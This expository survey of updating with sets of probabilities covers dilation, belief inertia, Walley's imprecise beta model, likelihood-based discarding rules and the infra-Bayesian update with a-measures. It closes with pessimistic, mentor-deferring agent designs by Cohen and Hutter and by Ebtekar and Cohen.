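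The conflict appears when a maximin agent is offered a ticket that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the announcement, the agent expects to gain 0.1 and would buy the ticket. After either "match" or "mismatch", its expected gain could be as low as −0.4, so it would decline. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 0.1 extra to buy the ticket before hearing the announcement.

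The philosopher Roger White argued that a version of this example refutes credal sets altogether. The agent knows nothing about the second coin, he reasoned, so hearing that the fair coin matched it can't be evidence about the fair coin. He also argued that the agent knows beforehand that its range will soon be 0 to 1, and that an agent should already believe what it knows it will reasonably believe later.

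Defenders answer the second complaint by looking at the distributions one at a time. For any fixed b, "match" and "mismatch" are equally likely, and the probability of heads on the fair coin becomes b after "match" and 1 − b after "mismatch". These average to 1/2, so each distribution's current probability of heads equals the average of its updated probabilities. The sets after the two announcements also differ, even though both give heads a range of 0 to 1, because heads is likely where b is high after "match" but where b is low after "mismatch". According to the encyclopedia, the range of probabilities for one event is therefore a poor summary of what an agent believes.

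Joyce answers the first complaint by saying that the announcement is evidence about the fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which way it points. If b is 0.9, a match makes heads on the fair coin 90% likely. The announcement is irrelevant only if b is exactly 1/2, so an agent that stays at 1/2 is acting as if it knew that. If the agent instead knew that b was between 0.6 and 0.9, "match" would move the probability of heads on the fair coin to between 0.6 and 0.9, and "mismatch" would move it to between 0.1 and 0.4. The announcement would then be clearly relevant, and there would be no dilation, because neither range contains 1/2. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that dilation requires some distributions in the set to make the event and the observation positively correlated and others to make them negatively correlated.

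Pedersen and Wheeler defend credal sets but think Joyce concedes too much. They accept dilation when the agent cannot rule out an unknown interaction, for example when the second of two fair-looking tosses may depend on the first. They call this proper dilation and regard it as a useful warning. In the case of the matching coins, they think the agent may reasonably treat the announcement as irrelevant to the fair coin and stay at 1/2. The drawback is that the agent then needs one set of joint distributions for what the announcement implies about the fair coin and a different set for what the fair coin implies about the announcement.

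They use a betting game to argue that staying at 1/2 is harmless. The agent guesses how the fair coin landed, and wins or loses one euro, but only when the coins match. If it guesses by tossing another fair coin, its expected gain is zero for every b. That is correct, but it seems to support using the dilated set instead. An agent whose probability of heads is exactly 1/2 is indifferent between tossing and always guessing heads, which has an expected gain of 2b − 1 per match and so loses money on average when b is below 1/2. A maximin agent with the dilated set has a reason to toss, because no other way of guessing avoids an expected loss for every b.

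Other views also have similar problems. The encyclopedia mentions Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum's suggestion that learning an "if and only if" statement has unintuitive effects even with a single prior. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories lets a rational agent become less opinionated as it gathers evidence. Gong and Meng compare element-by-element updating with rival rules for sets in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, and find that an agent choosing among them must consider sure loss as well as dilation.

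Dilation looks defensible as an account of what the agent should believe about the fair coin. Paying to avoid the announcement is harder to accept, and dilation alone doesn't cause it. The plan "buy the ticket whatever I hear" still guarantees an expected gain of 0.1, so the agent would have no reason to avoid the announcement if it could count on itself to follow that plan.

### Inertia

A set can also be too wide to learn from. Suppose the agent knows nothing about which urn it has, so that its probability for "80 red" runs all the way from 0 to 1. If a distribution starts with probability w for "80 red", a red draw changes it to

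0.8w / (0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)).

This takes every value from 0 to 1 as w goes from 0 to 1, so the range after the draw is again 0 to 1. Twenty red draws in a row, with replacement, multiply the odds on "80 red" by about a trillion, but a distribution that started at one in a quadrillion only reaches about 0.001, and the set contains others that started even lower. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the encyclopedia traces the problem back at least to a 1980 book by Levi.

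Removing a small margin at each end of the range of w helps. Removing only 0 and 1 is not enough, because the set would still contain values arbitrarily close to them. If w runs from 0.001 to 0.999, ten red draws raise the lowest probability of "80 red" from 0.001 to about 0.999. Walley was untroubled by the problem for roughly this reason. He thought that complete ignorance was a rather trivial state from which nobody should expect anything useful, and that sets close to it can lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that complete ignorance is ever a legitimate state of belief.

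For a coin that could have any chance of heads, Walley proposed the imprecise beta model. A beta distribution is a prior over the coin's chance of heads that works like a record of imaginary earlier tosses. Walley's set contains every beta prior with a fixed total of s imaginary tosses, of which a fraction t were heads, where t can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. Before any real tosses, the probability of heads is t, so the set covers practically the whole range from 0 to 1. After a heads in n tosses, each prior gives the next toss a probability of heads of

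(a + st) / (n + s),

and the bounds, as t approaches 0 and 1, are a / (n + s) and (a + s) / (n + s). With s = 2, seven heads in ten tosses give a range from 7/12 to 9/12, or about 0.58 to 0.75. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range is about 0.699 to 0.701.

The model learns because s limits how much any of its priors can outweigh the data. With s = 2, even a prior probability of heads near 0 rises to about 1/3 after one head. The width of the range after n tosses is s / (n + s), so it falls to half after s tosses. The width also reflects how much evidence the agent has, whereas the probability that a single symmetrical prior gives for the next toss does not. That probability is 1/2 both before any tosses and after 100 heads in 200, while the range in Walley's model shrinks from 0–1 to about 0.495–0.505.

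Someone still has to choose s. As s approaches 0, the agent becomes almost certain of a second head after seeing one. If the set also keeps all the smaller values of s, then as s grows without limit, the set comes to include every prior and the agent never learns anything. Bernard reports suggested values of 1 and 2. One argument for choosing at least 1 uses the example of 8 successes in 10 trials. With s = 1, the probability that the true chance of success is at most 1/2 ranges from 11/1024 to 56/1024. This range includes the differing answers from all the usual significance tests and the "objective" Bayesian priors.

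The model also commits the agent to more than it appears to. With s = 2, the probability that the first two tosses will differ is (4/3) × t(1 − t), which is never more than 1/3. So before seeing a toss, an agent that is supposed to know nothing about the coin is at least two-thirds sure that the first two will match. Bernard calls this starting point "near-ignorance", and some such commitment seems necessary for learning when the agent conditions every distribution in the set and discards none.

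### Discarding unlikely members

An agent might also remedy inertia by discarding the distributions that predicted the evidence badly and conditioning the rest. Element-by-element updating discards a distribution only if it gave the evidence a probability of exactly zero. In the tossing example, a distribution on which the chance of heads is 0.01 stays in the set after seven heads in ten tosses.

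Maximum-likelihood updating does this as ruthlessly as possible, by keeping only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1993, for a special class of credal sets. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposed a compromise. The agent picks a threshold ρ between 0 and 1, and keeps a distribution P only if

P(E) ≥ ρ × (the highest probability that any member gave E).

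This is element-by-element updating at ρ = 0 and maximum-likelihood updating at ρ = 1. The threshold may differ between events, so an agent can set a lower one when it distrusts the source of the news.

The table below shows the result of applying each rule to seven heads in ten tosses. The first three rows start from complete ignorance, where the set includes every possible chance of heads and every mixture of them.

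| Way of updating | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|
| Element by element | 0 to 1 |
| Partial, with ρ = 1/2 | about 0.52 to 0.85 |
| Maximum likelihood | exactly 0.7 |
| Imprecise beta model, with s = 2 | about 0.58 to 0.75 |

Maximum-likelihood updating moves from total ignorance to a precise probability after ten tosses. It would do so after just one, and if that toss landed heads, it would assign heads probability 1. The threshold rule gives a more sensible answer, though ρ is as much a matter of choice as s.

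Discarding has costs of its own. An agent that throws out a distribution early cannot get it back when later evidence favours it, so the order in which the evidence arrives can affect what the agent ends up believing. Kovach shows that element-by-element updating is the only rule in his family that is sure to avoid this. The agent may also reverse its preferences. In one of Kovach's examples, an urn holds red, blue and yellow balls, and the credal set consists of these three distributions and their mixtures:

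| Red | Blue | Yellow | Probability of "not yellow" | Probability of red, given "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

At first, a bet on blue has a lower expectation of 0.2 and a bet on red only 0.1, so a maximin agent prefers blue. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. Conditioning every member of the set puts the probability of red between 0.25 and 0.75, while maximum-likelihood updating puts it at exactly 0.5. Under either rule, the two bets become equally good. With ρ = 1/2, the agent drops the distribution that made yellow likely, along with the mixtures closest to it. The probability of red is then between 0.3 and 0.75, so the agent now prefers to bet on red. Kovach defends such reversals, arguing that the agent has made a reasonable inference about which distributions to trust.

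Kovach's test is relative, so the distribution that gave the evidence the highest probability always passes, even if that probability was tiny. Hill (2021), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, wanted a rule that could also handle shocks, such as the market moves of August 2007 that Goldman Sachs's finance chief described as 25-standard-deviation events. His agent has several credal sets, one inside another. The larger the set, the vaguer the beliefs it represents and the more confidence the agent has in them. Each set has a probability threshold, which is lower for larger sets, and the agent keeps a distribution in a set only if it gave the evidence at least that probability. If no distribution in a small set passes, the agent gives up the beliefs specific to that set and uses a larger one.

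Suppose an agent tentatively takes a coin to be fair, with a threshold of 0.05, and falls back on a set containing every possible chance of heads, with a threshold of 0.001. Ten heads in a row have a probability of about 0.00098 if the coin is fair, so the agent drops this belief. In the larger set, a chance p survives if p¹⁰ is at least 0.001, which leaves chances from about 0.501 up to 1. The agent has moved from a precise belief to a vague one. Neither Bayes's rule applied to a single prior nor Kovach's rule allows this, because a set with one member always keeps it. But Hill's agent has to choose a whole family of sets and thresholds, which is hard for someone who turned to credal sets because they could not justify one number.

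### The coin game after heads

None of these ways of discarding makes any difference in the coin game. Since heads was equally likely in both environments, every member of the set survives a relative test, and an absolute threshold treats them all alike. The agent conditions every member on heads and is left facing this choice:

| After heads, the agent says | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
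|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After seeing heads, the agent is indifferent between the two answers, although in advance it preferred to say "tails" in this case. If the coin had landed tails, it would still have said "tails", which then guarantees 0.5, while "heads" guarantees 0. So the agent does as well as its plan if it happens to break the tie after heads in favour of "tails". Otherwise it matches the coin, which guarantees only 0.25.

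A rule that breaks ties in favour of the earlier plan would solve the problem in this version of the game but not in similar ones. Suppose REVERSE HEADS paid 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" on heads. Before the toss, always saying "tails" would still guarantee 0.5, against 0.3 for matching the coin. But after heads, saying "heads" would guarantee 0.1 and saying "tails" would guarantee 0, so the agent would strictly prefer to abandon its plan. An agent with private randomness abandons its plan even in the original game. After seeing heads, it gets the best guarantee by saying "heads" half of the time instead of the quarter it had planned, which lowers its guarantee, as judged before the toss, from 0.625 to 0.5.

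Bayes's rule updates every distribution in the set correctly after the toss, so the agent changes its mind because it takes the minimum again afterwards. Whether that change is irrational is a separate dispute. Before the toss, saying "tails" on tails contributed 0.5 to the agent's expected reward in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so REVERSE HEADS was the environment the agent most needed to guard against when deciding what to say on heads. Conditioning on heads removes both amounts from the calculation, while the infra-Bayesian update is designed to keep them.

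## The infra-Bayesian update

A credal set does not record what a plan would have earned on tails. Appel and Kosoy therefore attach two numbers to each distribution: the probability it gave to the observation, and how much the plan would have earned under it in the outcomes now ruled out. An agent that keeps both numbers follows its plan and says "tails" after heads.

### The scale factor and the off-branch value

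In Bayesian conditioning, the agent deletes the outcomes that the observation rules out, then scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. Diffractor and Vanessa separate these two steps and call the deletion the "raw update". In their example, one distribution gives an observation probability 0.5 and another gives it 0.01, so the totals left after the deletion are 0.5 and 0.01. An agent that updates each distribution separately scales both totals up to 1, and so loses the information that one distribution made the observation 50 times as likely as the other did.

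The deletion leaves a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total can be any non-negative number. This measure equals the conditioned distribution multiplied by the probability of the observation. A Bayesian with one distribution can ignore this scale factor because it multiplies the value of every option equally, but an agent with a set of distributions must keep it because the agent compares values under different distributions to find the worst distribution.

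An agent that kept only the scale factor would, perversely, usually find its worst case in the distribution that predicted the observation badly. A payoff of 1 after the observation adds 0.5 to a plan's expected value under one distribution and only 0.01 under the other. But under the second distribution, the observation had a 99% chance of not happening, so most of the plan's value lies in the other outcomes, and the agent needs to store that value too.

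An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is the scale factor and b is a non-negative number that stores off-branch value. (The "a" stands for "affine", the mathematical term for a linear function plus a constant.) The value of a payoff f under an a-measure is

λ × E_μ[f] + b.

If the agent started with a distribution P and observed E, then λ is P(E), μ is P given E, and b is P(not E) times the plan's expected payoff given not E. Multiplying the plan's expected payoff under μ by λ and adding b gives the whole plan's expected value under P, before the agent observed anything.

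In the coin game, suppose the coin has landed heads and the agent knows that it would have said "tails" on tails. Both scale factors are 0.5, the probability of heads. The off-branch values are 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, the amounts that saying "tails" on tails contributed to the plan.

| Environment | Scale factor | Off-branch value | Value of saying "heads" | Value of saying "tails" |
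|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Lower expectation | | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", because that guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25. These are the values it calculated before the toss for always saying "tails" and for matching the coin. It would also keep to its plan if REVERSE HEADS gave 0.1 for saying "heads" on heads, the change that made the element-by-element agent switch. Saying "heads" would then guarantee 0.3, which is still less than 0.5. If the agent has private randomness, it still says "heads" a quarter of the time after seeing heads, because the values it compares are the same as before the toss.

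The off-branch value depends on the plan. If the agent had mistakenly committed to saying "heads" on tails, the off-branch values would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" would guarantee 0.25 and saying "tails" would guarantee 0, so the agent should say "heads". Given the mistake, that is also the best choice from the start.

So the update preserves comparisons between plans, but it does not find the best plan. An agent that always says "heads" guarantees 0.25. Changing its answer only on heads would lower the guarantee to 0, and changing it only on tails would leave it at 0.25, but changing both answers would raise it to 0.5. An agent that improved its plan one branch at a time could therefore get stuck at 0.25. This can't happen with a single prior, because the agent can maximize each branch separately.

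### The general rule

Diffractor and Vanessa gave the general rule in August 2020, in the second post of their series. Let h(f) be the lower expectation of a payoff f before the observation, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let L equal 1 in the outcomes where the event E happens and 0 in the others. Let g be the off-branch payoff, which is what the plan earns in each outcome where E does not happen. After the agent learns E, the updated value of f is

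[h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

The expression Lf + (1 − L)g is a plan that yields f if E happens and g if it does not, so the first term in the numerator is the guarantee of the whole plan. The term h((1 − L)g), which appears twice, is what the agent could guarantee if the plan yielded 0 after E, and h(L + (1 − L)g) is what it could guarantee if the plan yielded the maximum of 1 after E. The updated value therefore places the plan on a scale from 0, the worst possible continuation, to 1, the best.

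The denominator is the length of that scale, which is P(E) for a single distribution. For a set of distributions, it is better understood as how much what happens after E matters to the agent, given the utility it would have received if E had not occurred.

To apply the formula to the coin game, count each outcome as an environment together with a side of the coin. On tails, g is 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent earned nothing on heads, its guarantee would be the smaller of 0.5 and 0.25, which is 0.25. If it earned 1 on heads, the guarantee would be the smaller of 1 and 0.75, which is 0.75. The denominator is therefore 0.5, and the updated values are

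"heads": (0.25 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0

"tails": (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.5.

In terms of a-measures, the agent subtracts 0.25 from both off-branch values, then divides these values and both scale factors by 0.5. Both scale factors rise from 0.5 to 1. The off-branch value stays at 0.5 for COPY and falls from 0.25 to 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Subtracting the same amount from both off-branch values doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the choice depends only on the difference between them.

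Dynamic consistency follows by rearranging the formula. If S is the denominator, then

h(Lf + (1 − L)g) = h((1 − L)g) + S × (updated value of f).

For a given g, only the updated value of f on the right-hand side depends on f. So among plans with the same g when E does not happen, a plan whose continuation has a higher updated value also had a higher guarantee at the start, provided S is above zero. The agent therefore has to remember what it would have done after observations it never made, whereas a Bayesian can forget this.

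The order in which evidence arrives doesn't matter as long as g stays the same. Updating on one event and then another gives the same result as updating once on both, because either way the agent evaluates a plan that yields f if both happen and g otherwise. An agent that discards unlikely distributions may get different results depending on the order.

The rule breaks down when S is zero. Suppose the agent in the coin game had also considered a third environment, in which the coin always lands tails and the reward is 0.2 whatever the agent says. Seeing heads rules out that environment, so an agent updating element by element would drop it. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps it in the set with a scale factor of 0 and an off-branch value of 0.2. Both answers then guarantee exactly 0.2, so S is zero and the formula divides by zero.

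Appel and Kosoy compare this to a Bayesian conditioning on an event of probability zero. The comparison is a little generous to the update, since seeing heads was possible in COPY and REVERSE HEADS. The agent's indifference is consistent with its earlier view, because the third environment had already capped every plan's guarantee at 0.2. But it is strange for an agent to lose interest in a choice because of an environment it knows it isn't in. Appel and Kosoy address this by putting a prior over several infradistributions, so that one in which the agent's choices no longer matter drops out.

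### When the off-branch payoff cancels

Suppose h is the expected value under a single distribution P. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the numerator becomes

E_P[Lf] + E_P[(1 − L)g] − E_P[(1 − L)g] = E_P[Lf].

In the same way, the denominator becomes E_P[L], which is P(E). The updated value of f is therefore E_P[Lf] / P(E), which is the expected value of f given E and doesn't depend on the off-branch payoff g. If f pays 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise, this is P(A and E) / P(E), which is Bayes's rule.

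The same calculation works for indirect evidence, such as a draw from the doubtful urn. L is then the probability that each possible urn would produce the observation: 0.8 for "80 red" and 0.2 for "20 red" if the agent draws a red ball. Starting from even weights, and writing X for the expected off-branch payoff, the updated probability of "80 red" is

(0.4 + X − X) / (0.5 + X − X) = 0.8,

the answer that ordinary conditioning gave.

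Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, uses the sure-thing principle to explain this independence from g. Under that principle, a payoff that two options share cannot affect the choice between them. According to Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), the updates that achieve dynamic consistency for maximin agents depend on the decision the agent faces.

With a set, the minimum of a sum need not equal the sum of the minimums, so g generally stays in the formula, as the coin game shows. If tails paid 1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0.5, saying "tails" on tails would store the same off-branch value of 0.5 for both environments, and the updated values of "heads" and "tails" would both be 0. In the original game they were 0 and 0.5, although the rewards on heads were the same.

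As in that altered game, g cancels when every distribution in the set gives E the same probability and the plan has the same off-branch value under all of them. The infra-Bayesian update then reduces to element-by-element updating, because the probability of E multiplies every expected value by the same factor and the off-branch value adds the same constant to each. The two methods disagreed in the original coin game because the off-branch values differed, even though every distribution gave heads the same probability.

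### Fixed off-branch payoffs

A second example shows more clearly how g works. A box holds a white or black token. A bell rings with probability 0.9 if the token is white and 0.3 if it is black. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the colour. After hearing the bell, it may stake any part of its 50 cents on either colour at even odds. If the bell had stayed silent, the agent would have received g dollars instead, whatever the colour.

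If the agent stakes x dollars on white, its plan has these expected values:

white: 0.9 × (0.5 + x) + 0.1g

black: 0.3 × (0.5 − x) + 0.7g.

A negative x means a stake on black. The value for white rises with x and the value for black falls, so the guarantee is highest where the two values are equal, at x = 0.5g − 0.25.

| Payoff if the bell had stayed silent | Best stake after the bell rings |
|---|---|
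| 0 | 25 cents on black |
| 0.5 | nothing |
| 1 | 25 cents on white |

An agent updating element by element stakes nothing in all three cases, because it knows only that the token is white or black. A Bayesian who began with even weights now gives white a probability of 0.75 and stakes the full 50 cents on it, also in all three cases.

The infra-Bayesian's stakes make sense as parts of a plan. When silence pays nothing, the agent earns money only if the bell rings. The bell rarely rings with a black token, so the agent expects to earn little in that case and moves money to black. When silence pays a dollar, a black token already gives the agent a 70% chance of that dollar, so it protects the white case instead. As an opinion about the token, however, a stake on black looks backwards, because the bell is evidence for white. Whether beliefs may depend on payoffs in this way is disputed.

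Gilboa and Schmeidler had studied rules of this kind in a 1993 paper on updating. According to Pires, these rules fix one payoff for the outcomes where E does not happen. After E, the agent ranks its options as it would have ranked them beforehand if each had that payoff whenever E failed to happen. The infra-Bayesian formula with that payoff as g produces the same ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every option's value and divides by the same positive number. Appel and Kosoy listed the extra data behind their update among their innovations. Kosoy has since said that an equivalent rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler, who describe beliefs as rankings of actions and don't use a-measures. She now sees the main novelty as combining the framework with reinforcement learning theory.

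The equivalence depends on which payoff the agent attaches. If it always uses the same constant, it can still abandon its plan. In the coin game, setting g to 0 everywhere or to 1 everywhere makes "heads" and "tails" equally good after heads. To recover the preference for "tails", the agent has to set g to what its plan would have earned on tails, which differs between the two environments.

The constants 0 and 1 do have simple interpretations. With g = 0, the updated lower probability of an event A is

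(lowest probability of A and E) / (lowest probability of E),

which is Bayes's formula with lower probabilities. With g = 1, the same formula holds for upper probabilities:

(highest probability of A and E) / (highest probability of E).

In both cases the agent may take the numerator from one distribution and the denominator from another, which element-by-element updating never allows. In the doubtful urn example, the probability of "80 red" starts between 0.25 and 0.75. After a red draw, g = 0 gives "80 red" a lower probability of about 0.57, the same as element-by-element updating. With g = 1, the upper probability of "20 red" is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23, so the lower probability of "80 red" is about 0.77.

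In 1989, Gilboa used the worst prize, g = 0. In the 1993 paper, he and Schmeidler argued that the best prize, g = 1, suits a pessimistic agent. Such an agent treats E as a disappointment, as if it would have received the best prize had E not occurred. They linked this choice to maximum-likelihood updating. Pires adds that it corresponds to the Dempster–Shafer rule, a standard way of updating in another theory of uncertain evidence.

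These links hold for agents whose choices fit both maximin with a credal set and a theory that uses a single "capacity", which assigns a number to each event without requiring the numbers for separate events to add up. They do not hold for every credal set. For example, after the bell rings, a maximum-likelihood agent keeps only the white hypothesis and stakes all 50 cents on white, whereas the rule with g = 1 stakes 25 cents. If the agent first enlarges its set to include every distribution that gives each event at least its lower probability under the original set, both rules stake all 50 cents on white.

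Element-by-element updating also has a place in this scheme, thanks to a condition in Pires. Suppose that, given E, the agent is indifferent between an option f and a sure payoff y. Then beforehand it should be indifferent between y for certain and a plan that pays f if E happens and y if it does not. Pires proved that a maximin agent meeting her other axioms satisfies this condition exactly when it conditions every distribution in the set, provided each of them gives E positive probability. In the notation of the infra-Bayesian rule, the element-by-element value of f is the number v that solves

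v = h(Lf + (1 − L)v).

In effect, the agent evaluates each option as if it would have earned that option's value had E not happened. This explains the middle row of the table for the bell. Keeping the 50 cents is worth 0.5 after the bell, and g is also 0.5, so the infra-Bayesian agent declines the bet, as the element-by-element agent does.

Pires prefers conditioning every distribution, arguing that a cautious agent should not reject one unless it is sure that the distribution is wrong. Attaching the best or worst prize may also change how cautious the agent is. *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (2009) examines rules for updating capacities, including a class that allows for both optimism and pessimism. Of its three rules, only the counterpart of element-by-element updating keeps the agent's relative optimism the same after the update. These are good reasons to condition every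 distribution if the aim is to revise an opinion, but they do not help an agent that wants to carry out its original plan.

### Beyond credal sets

An infra-Bayesian update of a credal set usually doesn't produce another credal set. When the bell rings and g = 0, the formula divides both hypotheses' scale factors by 0.3, which raises the white hypothesis from 0.9 to 3 and the black one from 0.3 to 1. In the coin game, both scale factors end up at 1, but COPY keeps an off-branch value of 0.5. Neither result is a set of ordinary probability distributions.

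The difference affects how the agent bets. Suppose an agent has a credal set and its utility is linear in money. When offered a single bet at fixed odds, it can always do best by staking everything or nothing, because its guaranteed gain is proportional to its stake. The infra-Bayesian in the bell example stakes half of its money when g is 0 or 1, which no such agent would strictly prefer to both extremes.

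Two properties distinguish credal sets from the more general objects. With a credal set, halving all the payoffs of an option halves its lower expectation, and adding a fixed amount to all of them raises it by that amount. The halving property fails after heads in the coin game. An option that pays 1 in REVERSE HEADS and nothing in COPY has an updated value of 0.5, and halving its payoffs leaves that value unchanged. The addition property fails when the bell rings and g = 0. An option that pays 0.5 if the token is black and nothing if it is white has an updated value of 0. Adding 0.5 to both payoffs raises its value to 1, the lower of 1 under the black hypothesis and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 under the white one.

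An infradistribution, which is a closed, convex set of a-measures, can represent all these cases. The lower expectation of f is the smallest value of λE_μ[f] + b over the set. Normalization requires a constant payoff of 0 to have lower expectation 0 and a constant payoff of 1 to have lower expectation 1. A credal set is the special case in which the a-measures that determine the minimum all have λ = 1 and b = 0.

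Different sets of a-measures can give every payoff the same lower expectation. For example, if a set contains (λμ, b), adding the same measure with a larger b never changes a minimum. Appel and Kosoy therefore include every such redundant element, so that two infradistributions are identical whenever they give every payoff the same lower expectation. The full definition also admits some measures with negative parts, each paired with a b large enough to compensate. These additions are a technical convenience, because ordinary a-measures alone determine every minimum.

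The duality theorem then lets the agent dispense with the set and keep only h, the rule that assigns each payoff its lower expectation. For an infradistribution, h always has these properties:

- It is concave: h(tf + (1 − t)f′) is at least t × h(f) + (1 − t) × h(f′), for any t between 0 and 1.
- It is monotone: raising payoffs never lowers their value.
- It is uniformly continuous: small changes in payoffs make only small changes in value.
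- It is normalized: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

Conversely, every h with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution. Appel and Kosoy proved this for continuous payoffs between 0 and 1 on a compact metric space, which includes any finite set of outcomes. They used Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard method from convex analysis.

Each a-measure assigns values by a linear function plus a constant, so the minimum over a set of a-measures is concave. Conversely, a concave function h is the minimum of the straight lines (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) that touch it from above. Each line's slopes form a measure, which is nonnegative because h is monotone. The line's height at zero payoff is b, which is nonnegative because the line never falls below h and h(0) = 0.

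In the coin game after heads, for example, suppose an option pays t in REVERSE HEADS and nothing in COPY. Its updated value is the smaller of t and 0.5. Plotted against t, this value rises in a straight line until t = 0.5 and is flat after that. The rising line is the a-measure for REVERSE HEADS, and the flat line is the one for COPY. A credal set cannot produce this bend, because the value would have to be proportional to t.

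Ordinary probability distributions are the infradistributions for which h is linear, not just concave. The proof of Bayes's rule cancelled g using only linearity. Concavity means that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off and may make it better off, as when the agent tosses a coin to choose a colour for the unknown urn.

The theorem makes it harder to say what an infradistribution represents. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but dislikes variation in its payoffs, so it values a bet at the average of the two payoffs minus a tenth of the gap between them. This valuation has all four properties, and it equals the lower expectation for a credal set in which the chance of heads runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the range that Sir Percy uses. The agent and Sir Percy therefore have the same h, and the infra-Bayesian rule gives them the same updates, even though the agent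 dislikes risk and Sir Percy doesn't know the odds.

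## Agents that keep Bayesian probabilities in one layer and worst cases in another

An agent can follow Bayes's rule and still plan for the worst case if it does the two at different levels. It might put one prior over many possible worlds, update that prior in the ordinary way, and become pessimistic only when it chooses an action. Its learning is then exactly Bayesian. Or it might reverse the layers, treating each hypothesis as a credal set, judging that set by its worst member, and using ordinary probabilities to weight the hypotheses. In that case its learning is nearly Bayesian.

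### The worst of the most probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that starts with a countable set of models, each a complete account of how the world responds to actions, and gives every model a positive prior probability. After each observation, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule. It then takes models from most to least probable until their combined posterior probability exceeds a threshold β, and picks the policy whose worst expected reward over those models is highest. If four models have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, an agent with β = 0.95 considers the first three, and an agent with β = 0.5 considers only the first.

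This resembles the rules that discard unlikely members of a credal set, but the agent ignores a model only for the current decision. The model keeps its posterior probability, and the agent considers it again if later evidence favours it, so an early run of misleading observations does not exclude it permanently.

A pessimist tends not to explore, so the agent also has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring to the mentor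 falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses with equal probability between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half of the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let μ be the true world. Now imagine a twin of μ that behaves identically until E happens and pays nothing from then on. As long as E hasn't happened, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. If the twin is among the models that the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

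(1 − β) / (prior probability of the twin).

The designers don't need to know what E is or be able to recognize it, but β must be very high. If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while first. The resulting posterior would put much more weight on the true world and would serve as the new prior.

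The proof assumes that the true world is one of the models, that E is simple enough for the twin to be one too, and that the true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, as its inventors say.

In the coin game, suppose this agent starts with even weights on COPY and REVERSE HEADS and a β of 0.95, so that it considers both. After heads, each word has a worst-case value of 0, and if the game ends there, the agent calls its mentor. Without a mentor, it would be indifferent between the words, like the agent that updates element by element.

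*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the minimum. Its agent has one prior and maximizes expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large L. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. Suppose L = 99 and the agent expects 0.9 per step from carrying on as before, while a novel scheme will earn either 1 per step forever or −99 per step forever. If the bad outcome has probability p, the scheme is worth 1 − 100p, so the agent rejects it whenever p is above 0.001. A mentor takes over if even the agent's best policy has a value of −1 or less, which in this example means at least a 2% chance of the bad outcome. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

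The prior favours short programs, which makes p large enough in new situations. A moment is novel, in Ebtekar and Cohen's sense, if some short rule applied to the history picks it out for the first time. A program under which everything goes wrong at that moment is then also short, and past experience has not ruled it out. The twin in the 2020 proof worked the same way. Ebtekar and Cohen present this as a way of acting under Knightian uncertainty while staying fully Bayesian, and contrast it with taking a minimum over several priors.

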